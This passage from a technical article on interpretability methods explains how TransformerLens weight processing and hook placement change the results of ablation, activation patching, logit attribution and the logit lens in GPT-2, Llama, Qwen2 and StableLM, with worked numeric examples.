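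Rescaling a steering vector causes a similar mismatch. Suppose the difference between two activations is (4, 2, 0, 2) in the raw model, with length 4.90, and therefore (2, 0, −2, 0) in the processed one, with length 2.83. If the researcher rescales both to length 10, the raw vector has length 5.77 after LayerNorm subtracts its mean, while the processed vector still has length 10. The processed intervention is about 1.7 times as strong, although both would appear in a paper as "a steering vector of norm 10".

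Patching a single coordinate of the stream can also give different results after processing. Zeroing the first entry of the raw stream (4, 2, 0, 2) leaves (0, 2, 0, 2), which LayerNorm, before its gain and bias, turns into (−1, 1, −1, 1). The processed stream is (2, 0, −2, 0), and zeroing its first entry gives (0.58, 0.58, −1.73, 0.58) after the same step. Even copying one coordinate from another run can give different results. If the other run's raw stream is (6, 2, 0, 4), with mean 3, copying its first entry raises the raw entry by 2, from 4 to 6, but the processed entry by only 1, from 2 to 3. The proof for copying applies to whole vectors, so it doesn't cover patches to a few "residual neurons".

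### Zero ablation of a head

A single attention head is the most common place where a standard experiment gives different answers. In the raw model, a head's value vector at one position is

$$(x_2 \odot w + b)W_V + b_V = x_2\,\text{diag}(w)\,W_V + (b_V + bW_V),$$

where $x_2$ is the normalised stream and $w$ and $b$ are the gain and bias of the LayerNorm before the attention layer. The term in the last bracket is the same at every position and for every prompt. Call it $k$. The default processing moves the whole of $k$ out of the head, so the processed head's values, and with them its $z$, are smaller by exactly $k$:

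$$z_\text{processed} = z_\text{raw} - k, \qquad k = b_V + bW_V.$$

Zeroing $z$ removes both the head's input-dependent part and its constant in the raw model, but only the input-dependent part in the processed model. There, the constant is part of the layer's output bias, which the ablation doesn't change. The layer's outputs to the residual stream therefore differ by $kW_O$ between the two ablated models.

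For example, suppose a layer has two one-dimensional heads. The first has an input-dependent part of 1.6 and a constant of 5, as in the earlier example. The second has an input-dependent part of 2 and a constant of 1. Both output matrices equal 1 and the raw output bias is 0.5, so the processed output bias is 0.5 + 5 + 1 = 6.5. The first head's input-dependent part averages 1 over some dataset.

| Intervention | Layer output, raw weights | Layer output, processed weights |
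|---|---|---|
| None | 6.6 + 3 + 0.5 = 10.1 | 1.6 + 2 + 6.5 = 10.1 |
| Set the first head to its mean | 6 + 3 + 0.5 = 9.5 | 1 + 2 + 6.5 = 9.5 |
| Zero the first head | 0 + 3 + 0.5 = 3.5 | 0 + 2 + 6.5 = 8.5 |
| Zero both heads | 0.5 | 6.5 |
| Zero the output of the whole layer | 0 | 0 |

The last two rows are easy to confuse because a paper could describe either as "ablating the attention layer". Zeroing the layer's output also removes the output bias, so the result doesn't depend on where the constants were. Zeroing every head leaves that bias in place, and it differs between the versions.

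The TransformerLens guide to compatibility mode describes folding value biases as "Same numerics, fewer parameters". That is true of an ordinary forward pass, but a reader could easily think it also applies to ablations.

The effect of the discrepancy depends on the size of $kW_O$ and on how the later layers respond to it. The constant is the same for every prompt, but its effect on the logit difference varies because the downstream computation is non-linear. Each head also has its own constant, so ranking heads by how much damage their removal causes can give different orders in the raw and processed models. In the extreme case of a head whose input-dependent part is always zero, zero ablation does nothing in the processed model but can do a lot of damage in the raw one. When an experiment zeroes many heads at once, such as every head outside a proposed circuit, the discrepancy includes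 one constant per head, and these constants may partly cancel or accumulate.

Neither version gives the correct answer, because the two experiments remove different things. The processed version comes closer to measuring what a head contributes by reading its input, since $k$ doesn't depend on the input. But the reason for preferring mean ablation still applies after processing, because the input-dependent part has a nonzero average that folding the parameters leaves in place. This is why, in the table, zeroing the first processed head gives 8.5 and mean ablation gives 9.5.

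A researcher can reproduce either experiment in the other version of the model. Zeroing $z$ in the processed model has the same effect as setting it to $k$ in the raw one, and zeroing $z$ in the raw model has the same effect as setting it to $-k$ in the processed one. Computing $k$ requires the raw parameters, because the processed model no longer stores $b$ or the original value bias.

The same applies to a hook that zeroes the value vectors at every position the head attends to. It also applies to a hook on the head's output after multiplication by $W_O$. TransformerLens computes this output separately for each head only on request, because storing it takes a lot of GPU memory.

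Editing the attention weights can also make the raw and processed models differ because of the constant. Suppose a head gives weights of 0.7 and 0.3 to two positions with raw values of 6 and 8, and processed values of 1 and 3 plus a constant of 5 in the output bias. Zeroing the second weight gives 0.7 × 6 = 4.2 in the raw model and 0.7 × 1 + 5 = 5.7 in the processed one, because the raw model loses 30% of the constant and the processed model loses none. If the researcher instead sets the second position's score to minus infinity before the softmax, the first weight becomes 1 and both models give 6. Patching in a whole attention pattern from another run also gives the same result in both, since that pattern sums to 1.

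### The normalised input

The vector that leaves a LayerNorm and enters the next matrix is $x_2 \odot w + b$ in the raw model and $x_2$ in the processed one. Converting the first to the second requires subtracting the bias $b$ and dividing by the gain $w$, so $T$ scales the coordinates by different amounts and $c$ isn't zero. In the earlier folding example, the gain was (2, 1, 1, 1), the bias was (0, 0, 1, 0), and the next layer had weights (1, 1, 1, 1) and no bias. Zeroing this vector makes the next layer output 0 with raw weights but 1 with processed weights, because folding moved the LayerNorm's bias into that layer's bias.

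This is also the one hook point where the basic equation holds only for some vectors. After folding, the library centres the weights that read from the LayerNorm, which doesn't change the output as long as $x_2$ has mean zero. Activations from other runs have mean zero, and so do their averages, so copying and mean ablation remain safe. An arbitrary noise vector may not have mean zero. For example, adding (1, 0, 0, 0) raises the next layer's output by 1 with raw weights and by 2 with folded weights. If the library has also centred the folded weights to (0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25), the output rises by 0.75.

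Whether this problem arises depends on where the library puts the hook. TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/components/ 93%* (2024) shows `hook_normalized` after the gain and bias, so unprocessed and processed models hold different values there. In TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/components/layer_norm.py* (2026), the hook comes before the gain and bias, and both models hold $x_2$. The comment above the hook still places it on the LayerNorm's output, which is no longer accurate for the unprocessed model. With the newer placement, zero ablation and noise with mean zero give the same results in both models, but the vector (1, 0, 0, 0) still has different effects (2 and 0.75) because of the centred reading weights. In TransformerBridge, the old name `hook_normalized` now refers to the output of the normalisation module, which with raw weights includes the gain and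 bias, according to TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Model Structure*.

### Same or different, by hook point

The results below are for GPT-2 and other models with LayerNorm and biases. "Different" means that the effect differs between raw and processed weights unless the relevant constants are zero or don't affect the measure. The fixed vector contains the same numbers in both versions.

| Hook point | Copy from another run | Mean ablation | Zero ablation | Add a fixed vector | Zero one coordinate |
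|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | same | same | same | same | different |
| Whole attention or MLP output | same | same | same | same | different |
| One head's values or $z$ | same | same | different | same | different |
| One head's output, after $W_O$ | same | same | different | same | different |
| Attention weights | same | same | different | different, unless its entries sum to 0 | different |
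| Normalised input, after gain and bias | same | same | different | different | different |
| Queries, keys, MLP neurons | same | same | same | same | same |

The last row is all "same" because the default processing doesn't change these activations, so someone who ablates individual MLP neurons in GPT-2 can compare results across the two versions without correction.

### Other architectures

Pythia, a family of open models from EleutherAI, has LayerNorm and biases like GPT-2, so the table applies to it unchanged. In Llama-type models, nearly all the differences in the table disappear. These models use RMSNorm, which has no bias, and their attention layers have none either, so $k$ is zero. The library also leaves their residual stream uncentred. The raw and processed models therefore have identical values everywhere except at the normalised input and the logits, and every intervention elsewhere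 gives the same result in both, including single-coordinate edits and noise scaled to the embeddings. At the normalised input, the two versions differ only by the gain. Zero ablation there gives the same result in both, but adding a fixed vector does not. With a gain of (2, 1, 1, 1) and next-layer weights of 1, adding (1, 0, 0, 0) raises the output by 1 in the raw model and by 2 in the processed one.

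Qwen2 falls between these cases because it uses RMSNorm but has biases on its queries, keys and values. The library still folds the value biases, since this doesn't depend on the type of normalisation. The processed and unprocessed models therefore differ by the value bias when one head is zero-ablated. Qwen2 uses grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one set of values. Before version 3, TransformerLens repeated the shared bias for each query head in the group and multiplied each copy by that head's output matrix. With that code, the heads in a group all lose the same constant from $z$, but different constants from their outputs. The query and key biases are not folded and cause no difference.

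| Model | Normalisation | Constant $k$ that leaves the head | Zero-ablating one head |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, Pythia | LayerNorm | $b_V + bW_V$ | different |
| GPT-Neo | LayerNorm, no value bias | $bW_V$ | different |
| Llama | RMSNorm, no biases | 0 | same |
| Qwen2 | RMSNorm, value bias | $b_V$ | different |

Looking for a value bias in the checkpoint isn't enough, because the LayerNorm's bias can produce a constant by itself, as it does in GPT-Neo. The table also shows that a check on one model family is weak evidence about another. A team that zero-ablated heads on Llama with and without weight processing would get the same results apart from rounding, and could wrongly conclude that processing doesn't affect its GPT-2 results either.

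### The measure

Even when an intervention has the same effect on the model, the reported number can differ if the measure isn't a function of the probabilities. Centring the unembedding subtracts the average logit over the vocabulary from every logit, and this average changes from run to run.

Suppose the right answer has a logit of 15 in the clean run, 10 in the corrupted run and 13 in the patched run, and the mean logits over the vocabulary in those runs are 2, −1 and 0. The table also includes a wrong answer for comparison.

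| Run | Right answer, raw | Wrong answer, raw | Vocabulary average | Right answer, centred | Wrong answer, centred | Logit difference, both versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 15 | 12 | 2 | 13 | 10 | 3 |
| Corrupted | 10 | 14 | −1 | 11 | 15 | −4 |
| Patched | 13 | 13 | 0 | 13 | 13 | 0 |

Recovery is (13 − 10) / (15 − 10) = 0.6 when measured by the raw logit of the right answer, and (13 − 11) / (13 − 11) = 1.0 when measured by the centred logit. One researcher would report that the patch restores part of the behaviour and another that it restores all of it, from the same intervention on the same model. Both would get 4/7, or about 0.57, if they used the logit difference. The raw and centred logits would also have given the same recovery as each other if the vocabulary average had been equal in all three runs, because it would have cancelled from the recovery formula.

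The centred logit is the average of the logit differences between the answer and every token in the vocabulary, so, unlike a raw logit, it can be calculated from the probabilities. A researcher with the HuggingFace model can get centred logits by subtracting the mean over the vocabulary from the logits at each position. Another option is to load the TransformerLens model without the centring, as the code in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning for an hour* does before it compares a modified GPT-2 in TransformerLens with the HuggingFace original. That code turns off `fold_ln` and `center_unembed` but leaves centring of the writing weights and folding of the value biases at their defaults, neither of which affects the logits.

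Zhang and Nanda compare three metrics: the probability of the right answer, the normalised logit difference, and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the output distribution is from the clean run's. All three depend only on probabilities, as do log probability and accuracy, so centring changes none of them.

Researchers often look at single logits to check whether a patch raised the right answer or only lowered the wrong one. In the example, the patch increases the logit difference by 4. With raw logits, the right answer rises by 3 and the wrong one falls by 1, while with centred logits, the right answer rises by 2 and the wrong one falls by 2. The log probabilities of the two answers change by the same amounts whether or not the logits are centred.

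## Attribution scores under raw and processed weights

Activation patching needs a separate run for every location a researcher tests. Attribution methods avoid this by estimating each component's contribution from stored activations and either the unembedding or a gradient. Weight processing changes several of these quantities. The scores stay the same only if the code takes all the quantities from one version of the model and applies every step that version requires.

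### Direct logit attribution

Direct logit attribution splits a logit difference into contributions from the vectors $y_i$ that the heads, MLPs, embeddings and layer biases add to the final residual stream $r$. With raw weights, the logit of token $v$ is

$$\ell_v = \left(\frac{rP}{\sigma} \odot w + b\right)\cdot u_v + \beta_v,$$

where $P$ subtracts the mean, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the stream at that position, $w$ and $b$ are the gain and bias of the final LayerNorm, and $u_v$ and $\beta_v$ are the token's unembedding vector and bias. Once the run has finished, $\sigma$ is just a number, and everything else in the formula is linear. Each component therefore gets the score

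$$s_i = \left(\frac{y_iP}{\sigma}\odot w\right)\cdot d, \qquad d = u_\text{right} - u_\text{wrong}.$$

The code centres the component's output, divides it by the run's standard deviation, multiplies it by the gain and projects it onto the difference between the two unembedding vectors. The scores add up to the logit difference, apart from a constant that comes from $b$ and $\beta$.

With processed weights, the unembedding already includes the gain, so the multiplication is unnecessary and three steps remain. TransformerLens' `logit_attrs` function subtracts the mean, divides by the stored standard deviation and projects onto the unembedding (TransformerLens, *Coverage for transformer_lens/ActivationCache.py*, 2026). It never applies a gain or checks whether the unembedding contains one, so the result omits the gain when the user has loaded a HookedTransformer with `fold_ln=False`.

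A four-dimensional example shows how this can affect a ranking. The final stream is (2, 2, −2, −2), with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. The gain is (1, 3, 1, 1), there are no biases, and $d$ is (1, 1, 0, 0).

| Component | Output | Raw weights, with gain | Folded weights | Raw weights, gain left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (−1, 0, 1, 0) | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Head | (3, 0, −3, 0) | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
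| MLP | (0, 2, 0, −2) | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Sum | (2, 2, −2, −2) | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The folded column uses the direction (0, 2, −1, −1), which is $w \odot d$ minus its mean. Both correct calculations rank the MLP first, while the faulty one ranks the head first. Leaving out the gain can also reverse a score's sign. A component that wrote (2, −1, −1, 0) would score −0.5 with the gain and 0.5 without it. If the gain were the same in every coordinate, leaving it out would only rescale all the scores, so how much the error distorts the results depends on how uneven the gain is.

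In the bottom row, the faulty scores add up to 2, but the model's actual logit difference is 4. Comparing the sum of the scores with the logit difference catches the mistake, provided the sum includes the biases.

### Are raw attributions wrong?

The TransformerLens guide to compatibility mode recommends processed weights for direct logit attribution because "raw HF weights produce different (wrong) attributions." The table shows that this isn't always true. For a logit difference, the embeddings, the MLPs and whole attention layers get identical scores with raw and processed weights if the code includes the gain.

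The scores differ in two other cases, but neither set is wrong unless the code omits the gain. The first is attribution to a single logit. Centring the unembedding subtracts each component's average score over the whole vocabulary from its score, so a component that raises every logit by 1 scores 1 with raw weights and 0 with processed ones. The second is attribution to single heads, which depends on where the value biases are.

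This mistake has become easier to make since version 3 of TransformerLens, in which the bridge keeps the raw weights on loading. According to the release notes, users whose work depends on folded weights should turn the processing on. A researcher who copies the three-step recipe from older analysis code and applies it by hand to a raw bridge or a HuggingFace model will omit the gain and see no error message.

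### Credit for constants

Folding the value biases moves each head's constant $k$ from the head's output to the layer's output bias. An attribution score is linear in the component's output, so the part of the score that comes from $k$ also moves from the head to the bias.

In the two-headed layer from the previous section, the heads had input-dependent parts of 1.6 and 2 and constants of 5 and 1, and the raw output bias was 0.5. Suppose each unit the layer writes adds 0.1 to the logit difference.

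| Component | Score, raw weights | Score, processed weights |
|---|---|---|
| First head | 0.66 | 0.16 |
| Second head | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Output bias | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| Whole layer | 1.01 | 1.01 |

The order of the heads reverses. The raw scores correctly measure how much each head writes in the direction that favours the right token, but they include a constant amount that the head would write on any prompt. In the processed model, the library's full decomposition puts that amount in a row labelled "bias", which collects the biases of all the layers. A bar chart of only the heads therefore includes these constants with raw weights and omits them with processed weights.

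To get scores that don't depend on whether the weights are raw or processed, a researcher can subtract each head's average output over a dataset from its output before computing the score. The constant that differs between the two versions is in both the output and the average, so it cancels.

The final LayerNorm also has a bias, and no component gets credit for it in either version. For GPT-2 small, the main TransformerLens demo notebook gives its folded value as 2.8995 for "John" and 1.6034 for "Mary", so the bias alone adds about 1.30 to the logit difference in favor of "John". On the clean prompt from the first section, the logit difference is 4.276, but the components' scores must add up to only 2.98. On the corrupted prompt, the logit difference is −2.738, but the scores must add up to −4.03. This doesn't affect activation patching, because the bias term is the same in every run and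 cancels from the recovery formula.

### The logit lens

The logit lens applies the final LayerNorm and the unembedding to the residual stream at an earlier layer, to see which token the model would predict if it stopped there. Many analyses normalise the stream with the model's own final LayerNorm and multiply by the unembedding matrix without adding the unembedding bias, which can make results differ between folded and unfolded weights. In an unfolded model, the result still includes the LayerNorm's bias, because the LayerNorm adds it before the multiplication. Folding moves that bias into the unembedding bias, so the same code then applies no bias at all.

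According to the documentation in the library's source code, scores can be computed with or without the bias, and users who want to leave it out should load the model with `fold_ln=True`. The choice affects which token scores highest. In GPT-2 small, the folded bias reaches 7.03 for the comma and 6.98 for "the", and falls to −3.84 for the rarest tokens. According to the demo, it roughly reflects how common each token is. A token with a bias of −3.84 that leads the comma by 5 logits without the bias would trail it by 5.9 with the bias. The model's full unembedding step, which includes the unembedding bias, gives the same predictions with raw and processed weights.

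The Tuned Lens tutorial studies how GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1754 to 17" with a later year. A tuned lens passes the stream through the layer's learned linear map and bias, then through the final LayerNorm and the unembedding, which is why Tuned Lens doesn't fold the LayerNorm gain into the unembedding. Code that multiplied by the checkpoint's gain and then projected onto a folded unembedding would count the gain twice. In the four-dimensional example, the MLP's score would become 7 instead of 3.

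The tutorial leaves the other processing options at their defaults, so TransformerLens still centres the residual stream. This doesn't affect a plain logit lens, because the final LayerNorm removes the mean anyway. It can slightly change a tuned lens's predictions if the lens's learned map $A$ was fitted to raw activations, because the map comes before that LayerNorm. Subtracting a mean $m$ from the stream changes the map's output by $-m\mathbf{1}A$, where $\mathbf{1}$ is the all-ones vector. This change need not lie along $\mathbf{1}$, and the LayerNorm can't remove it if it doesn't. Turning off `center_writing_weights` as well would avoid the problem.

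### Attribution patching

Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, introduced this method as a linear approximation to activation patching. The researcher runs the model on both prompts, computes the gradient of the measure with respect to an activation, and multiplies it by the difference between the clean and corrupted activations:

$$\text{score} = \nabla M(a_\text{corr}) \cdot (a_\text{clean} - a_\text{corr}).$$

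Here $M$ is the measure as a function of the activation $a$. One backward pass gives the gradient at every place in the model, so *RelP* (2025) counts two forward passes and one backward pass in total. The demo in the first section needed 204 patched runs for the same grid of layers and positions.

The score is the same with raw and processed weights if the measure ignores a constant added to all logits. By the rule from the previous section, the activations are related by $a' = aT + c$, and the measure satisfies $M(a) = M'(aT + c)$. The chain rule gives

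$$\nabla M(a) = \nabla M'(a')\,T^\top.$$

Writing $\delta$ for the difference between the raw clean and corrupted activations,

$$\nabla M(a)\cdot\delta = \nabla M'(a')\,T^\top\cdot\delta = \nabla M'(a')\cdot\delta T.$$

Because $c$ cancels, the difference between the processed activations is exactly $\delta T$, so the two scores are equal. The exception for the normalised input doesn't matter here, because the clean and corrupted vectors, and everything on the line between them, have mean zero before the gain.

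The condition on the measure is necessary because, if a researcher measures a single logit, the processed score equals the raw score minus the estimated change in the average logit over the vocabulary.

The proof also covers two common variants. Edge attribution patching scores a connection between two components by multiplying the change in the earlier one's output by the gradient at the later one's input. *Beyond Patching* (2026) describes a version that averages the gradient along a straight line between the corrupted and clean embeddings, because the gradient at a single point can be nearly zero even when the connection matters. Processing maps each point on that line to the corresponding point in the processed model, so the averaged gradients also give equal scores.

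The approximation can still be inaccurate. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compares the scores for individual edges with the effects of patching them, and reports a weak correlation ($R^2 = 0.27$), with scores about twice as large as the measured effects. Weight processing would not explain a gap of this kind between the two methods.

### Gradient times activation, and single coordinates

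Some attribution methods multiply the gradient by the activation itself instead of by a difference. The constant then no longer cancels:

$$\nabla M(a)\cdot a = \nabla M'(a')\cdot(a' - c).$$

Gradient-times-activation scores for the raw and processed models differ by $\nabla M'(a')\cdot c$. For a head's $z$, where $c = -k$, the raw score is larger by the gradient times $k$. If the gradient is 0.1 and $z$ is 6.6 in the raw model and 1.6 in the processed one, the scores are 0.66 and 0.16. This is the same discrepancy as in zero ablation, because gradient times activation estimates the effect of moving the activation to zero. Multiplying the gradient by the difference from a corrupted run, where $z$ is 6 in the raw model and 1 in the processed one, gives 0.06 in both.

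For the whole residual stream of GPT-2, $c$ is zero and the total is unchanged, but the scores for individual coordinates still change. Suppose the corrupted stream is (4, 2, 0, 2), the clean stream is (6, 2, 0, 4), and the gradient is (0.3, −0.1, −0.1, −0.1). The gradient's entries add up to zero because changing the mean has no effect.

| | Coordinate 1 | Coordinate 2 | Coordinate 3 | Coordinate 4 | Total |
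|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference, raw | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | |
| Score, raw | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | −0.2 | 0.4 |
| Difference, processed | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | |
| Score, processed | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.4 |

Coordinates 2 and 3 are identical in the two raw runs, but each gets a quarter of the total attribution after processing. A list of "the most important residual dimensions" therefore depends on whether the weights are raw or processed, even when the list is based on a difference between runs.

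### Freezing or recomputing the scale

Direct logit attribution keeps $\sigma$ at its value in the original run. But removing a component changes the length of the stream, and therefore $\sigma$, which rescales every other component's contribution. The direct effect, which includes this rescaling, is the change in the logits after removing the component from the final stream and recomputing the LayerNorm.

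Differentiating through the LayerNorm is another way to account for the scale. The table shows all three calculations for the earlier example, where the logit difference is 4.

| Component | Scale frozen | Removed, scale recomputed | Gradient through LayerNorm, times output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Head | 1.5 | 0.8 | −1.5 |
| MLP | 3 | 2.6 | 1 |
| Sum | 4 | 3.9 | 0 |

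The sign of the embedding's score depends on the attribution method. The embedding works against the right answer, but it also reduces the stream's standard deviation. Removing it raises the standard deviation from 2 to 2.55, which reduces the other components' contribution from 4.5 to 3.5, below the original total of 4. The gradient column sums to zero because scaling the whole stream leaves the LayerNorm's output unchanged, so the gradient along the stream is zero. If the code treats $\sigma$ as a constant when computing the gradient, the gradient column becomes the same as the first column.

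Frozen scores add up to the logit difference, so they are suitable for dividing credit among components. Recomputed effects don't add up to it, but each one measures how the output of the final LayerNorm and unembedding would change without that component. Weight processing doesn't affect the choice between them, since the raw and processed weights give the same $\sigma$.

Libraries are inconsistent about which standard deviation they divide by, and TransformerLens uses both approaches within one file. `logit_attrs` uses the standard deviation of the final stream, while `accumulated_resid`, the function for the logit lens, recomputes it for each layer when the user asks for normalised streams up to the final layer. If the stream has a standard deviation of 2 at some layer and 10 at the end, then, ignoring biases, the logit difference at that layer is five times as large through the lens as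 through `logit_attrs`. The most likely token at that layer stays the same, but a plot of logit differences across layers has a different shape.

In ordinary activation patching, every later LayerNorm recomputes its scale from the patched residual stream. TransformerLens lets a researcher override this with a hook on the scale. *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* (Heimersheim, 2024) lists three earlier papers, by Bricken et al., McDougall et al. and Kissane et al., that freeze the scale to make LayerNorm linear. "The effect of a head on the logits" may therefore refer to different quantities in two papers, even if both use the same weights.

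### GPT-2 without LayerNorm

Heimersheim's own experiment tested a stronger kind of freezing than reusing each run's standard deviation, which leaves that run's output unchanged. He replaced the standard deviation with one average value for all inputs. When he did this to every LayerNorm in GPT-2 small at once, the model did not recover, and its loss either became undefined or stayed far above 20. When he replaced the LayerNorms gradually and fine-tuned the model in between, on about 500 million tokens in total, it recovered. The best model reached a loss of 3.000 on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, compared with 2.966 for a model he fine-tuned with its LayerNorms in place.

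Heimersheim takes the recovery as a sign that freezing the scale probably doesn't hide important behaviour. The recovery is weaker evidence for this than it may seem, because fine-tuning could have removed the model's dependence on something that the original model uses.

In a follow-up, *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) removed the LayerNorms from all four sizes of GPT-2, up to GPT-2 XL with 1.5 billion parameters. To measure how much the choice matters, they compared direct logit attribution with the recomputed direct effect for every attention head in three versions of GPT-2 small, on 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens. Their error measure is the average absolute gap between the two values, as a percentage of the average size of the direct effect.

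| Version of GPT-2 small | Error of direct logit attribution | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 49.07% | 29.92% to 66.10% |
| Fine-tuned with LayerNorm | 57.85% | 38.52% to 74.52% |
| Fine-tuned without LayerNorm | 0.00% | 0.00% to 0.00% |

In the original GPT-2 small (first row), a head's frozen score differs from its direct effect by about half of a typical effect. The last row must be zero because the two calculations are the same when the scale is constant. This confirms that the code is right and that the two methods differ only in how they handle the scale.

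That percentage applies to the logit of the correct next token, and it may not carry over to logit differences. From the definitions above, the error for a component $y$ is

$$\text{frozen score} - \text{direct effect} = \big((r-y)P \odot w\big)\cdot u_v\left(\frac{1}{\sigma_{-y}} - \frac{1}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\sigma_{-y}$ is the standard deviation after removing $y$. The factor in front of the last bracket measures how strongly the rest of the stream pushes the logit up or down. Part of that push may be common to all tokens, in which case it inflates the error for a single logit but cancels from a logit difference. Centring the unembedding would also remove it, so here the weight version can affect how accurate the frozen score appears to be.

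Baroni and colleagues also describe behaviour that a frozen scale would miss. Confidence neurons in the last MLP of GPT-2 medium write large vectors that affect all logits about equally, so direct logit attribution would give them scores near zero for any logit difference. Yet replacing the activation of any of the three strongest with its average raises the original model's loss. The effect disappears in the model without LayerNorm, which supports the view that these neurons work by changing the scale.

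Removing LayerNorm did not improve attribution patching. Nanda had called LayerNorm "a particularly thorny nonlinearity" for the method, because the gradient vanishes when a patch points along the residual stream. The team ran attribution patching and activation patching on 480 indirect-object prompts, at the residual stream before each layer of GPT-2 small. They summed the absolute errors over token positions and compared the version without LayerNorm with the one fine-tuned normally. The average improvement per layer was −0.026, with a standard deviation of 0.082 across layers, so the version without LayerNorm did very slightly worse. They conclude that the errors probably come from the model's other nonlinear parts, though the test covers only one task and one model size.

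## Where the hook sits in the computation

Two researchers can load the same weights, patch "the attention output" of the same layer, and still replace different vectors. The name can refer to a vector before a normalisation step in one library and after it in another. Comparing the logits of unpatched runs won't reveal this, because both models compute the right output.

### One block in order

A block is one attention layer and the MLP that follows it, together with their normalisation steps. The table lists the hook locations in the order they occur in the forward pass. TransformerLens prefixes its names for layer i with `blocks.i.`. The HuggingFace modules are those of StableLM-2 1.6B, a small open model from Stability AI, as defined in the code that jon-tow uploaded to the model's HuggingFace page in *merge*.

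| Place | TransformerLens | HuggingFace (StableLM-2) |
|---|---|---|
| Block input | `hook_resid_pre` | input of `layers[i]` |
| Normalised input to attention | `ln1.hook_normalized` | output of `input_layernorm` |
| Queries, keys, values | `attn.hook_q`, `hook_k`, `hook_v` | outputs of `q_proj`, `k_proj`, `v_proj` |
| Attention weights | `attn.hook_pattern` | input of `attention_dropout`, in one of three implementations |
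| Heads' outputs before projection | `attn.hook_z` | input of `o_proj` |
| Heads' outputs after projection | `attn.hook_result` | no module |
| Attention output | `hook_attn_out` | output of `o_proj` |
| Stream between attention and MLP | `hook_resid_mid` | input of `post_attention_layernorm` |
| Normalised input to MLP | `ln2.hook_normalized` | output of `post_attention_layernorm` |
| MLP output | `hook_mlp_out` | output of `mlp` |
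| Block output | `hook_resid_post` | output of `layers[i]` |

LLaMA uses the same module names. GPT-2 computes queries, keys and values in a single module, `c_attn`, which returns 2,304 numbers per position. A hook that patches the values must replace only the last 768 of those numbers.

In TransformerBridge, the old name `hook_q` points to the output of the query projection, according to the TransformerLens source code. A HuggingFace hook on `q_proj` reads the same vector. If the model uses rotary position embeddings, it rotates the query after this point. Patching before or after the rotation is equivalent when the query is copied between the same position in two runs, because both runs apply the same rotation. The results differ when a query $q$ is copied from position $s$ to a different position $t$. Patching before the rotation gives $qR_t$, while patching after it gives $qR_s$, which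 still encodes position $s$. HookedTransformer has a separate hook point, `hook_rot_q`, for the rotated query. In StableLM's HuggingFace code, the rotation is a plain function, so module hooks can't reach its result.

The attention weights are harder to reach. StableLM's "eager" implementation, which computes attention step by step, passes the weights through a dropout module that does nothing outside training. A hook on that module can read and replace them. HuggingFace normally uses a fused PyTorch routine instead, and the StableLM class for that routine never calls the dropout module, so the hook never fires, the patched run equals the corrupted run, and recovery is 0. Setting the model to return its attention weights looks like a logging option, but it makes the class fall back on the eager code, and the hook then works. TransformerBridge avoids this problem by always loading the eager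 version. Dumas lists StableLM among the models for which nnterp's access to attention weights is still unfinished.

Patching a single head before or after the output projection has the same effect if the patch copies the head's whole vector. The projection is linear, so replacing $z$ replaces $zW_O$. HuggingFace's `o_proj` sums the heads as it projects them, so a user of plain hooks has to edit the head's slice of its input, which in StableLM-2 is 64 of the 2,048 entries.

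The shape of $z$ can cause a patch to change the wrong values. HookedTransformer stores $z$ with a separate dimension for heads, so `z[:, :, 5]` selects head 5. If the tensor has one long vector per position, as in HuggingFace's code, the same expression selects one number per position, inside head 0. Zeroing it raises no error and has almost no effect. TransformerLens's guide to compatibility mode lists the reshaping of `hook_z` among the things the mode installs, but the bridge's constructor also calls the function that does the reshaping, so checking the tensor's shape is safer than relying on the guide.

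In models with a parallel residual, such as Pythia, attention and MLP both read the block input, and the block adds both outputs at the end, so there is no residual stream between them to patch. Patching the attention output can't affect the MLP of the same layer, whereas in GPT-2 it can. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* lists this design as a StableLM setting, `use_parallel_residual`, which is off by default. It also lists an optional normalisation of queries and keys. When that is on, a hook on `q_proj` reads the query before normalisation too.

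### Before and after normalisation

A patch at the block input affects more of the model than a patch at the normalised input. The block input goes to the attention layer and continues along the residual stream to every later component, while the normalised vector goes only to the attention layer. In the indirect-object experiment, patching the giver's position at the input of layer 0 gave a recovery of exactly 1. Patching the normalised vector at the same position would correct the first attention layer's input but leave the wrong name in the residual stream for the first MLP and everything after it.

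The other difference is the normalisation scale, which TransformerLens has hook points to isolate. `hook_attn_in` gives the attention layer its own copy of the stream before normalisation, so a patch there reaches the same component as a patch after normalisation. The two patches are equivalent if the researcher copies the whole vector from the clean run, because normalising the clean stream gives the clean normalised vector. They are not equivalent when the patch changes only part of the vector, as when path patching replaces one earlier head's contribution.

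Suppose the residual stream in the corrupted run is (2, 2, −2, −2), with standard deviation 2, and LayerNorm turns it into (1, 1, −1, −1). An earlier head contributed (3, 0, −3, 0) to the stream in this run and (1, 0, −1, 0) in the clean run, so the patch has to add (−2, 0, 2, 0).

| Where the change goes in | What the attention layer reads |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | (1, 1, −1, −1) |
| Before normalisation | (0, 1.41, 0, −1.41) |
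| After normalisation, divided by the old scale of 2 | (0, 1, 0, −1) |

When the change is made before normalisation, the second and fourth coordinates grow by 41%, even though the head never wrote to them. Removing part of the stream lowered the stream's standard deviation from 2 to 1.41, so LayerNorm divided the remaining values by a smaller number. Patching before normalisation therefore measures the head's influence through both its content and the scale, while patching afterwards measures only its influence through content. Direct logit attribution involves the same choice between a frozen and a recomputed scale at the end of the model, but in patching the choice arises at every layer.

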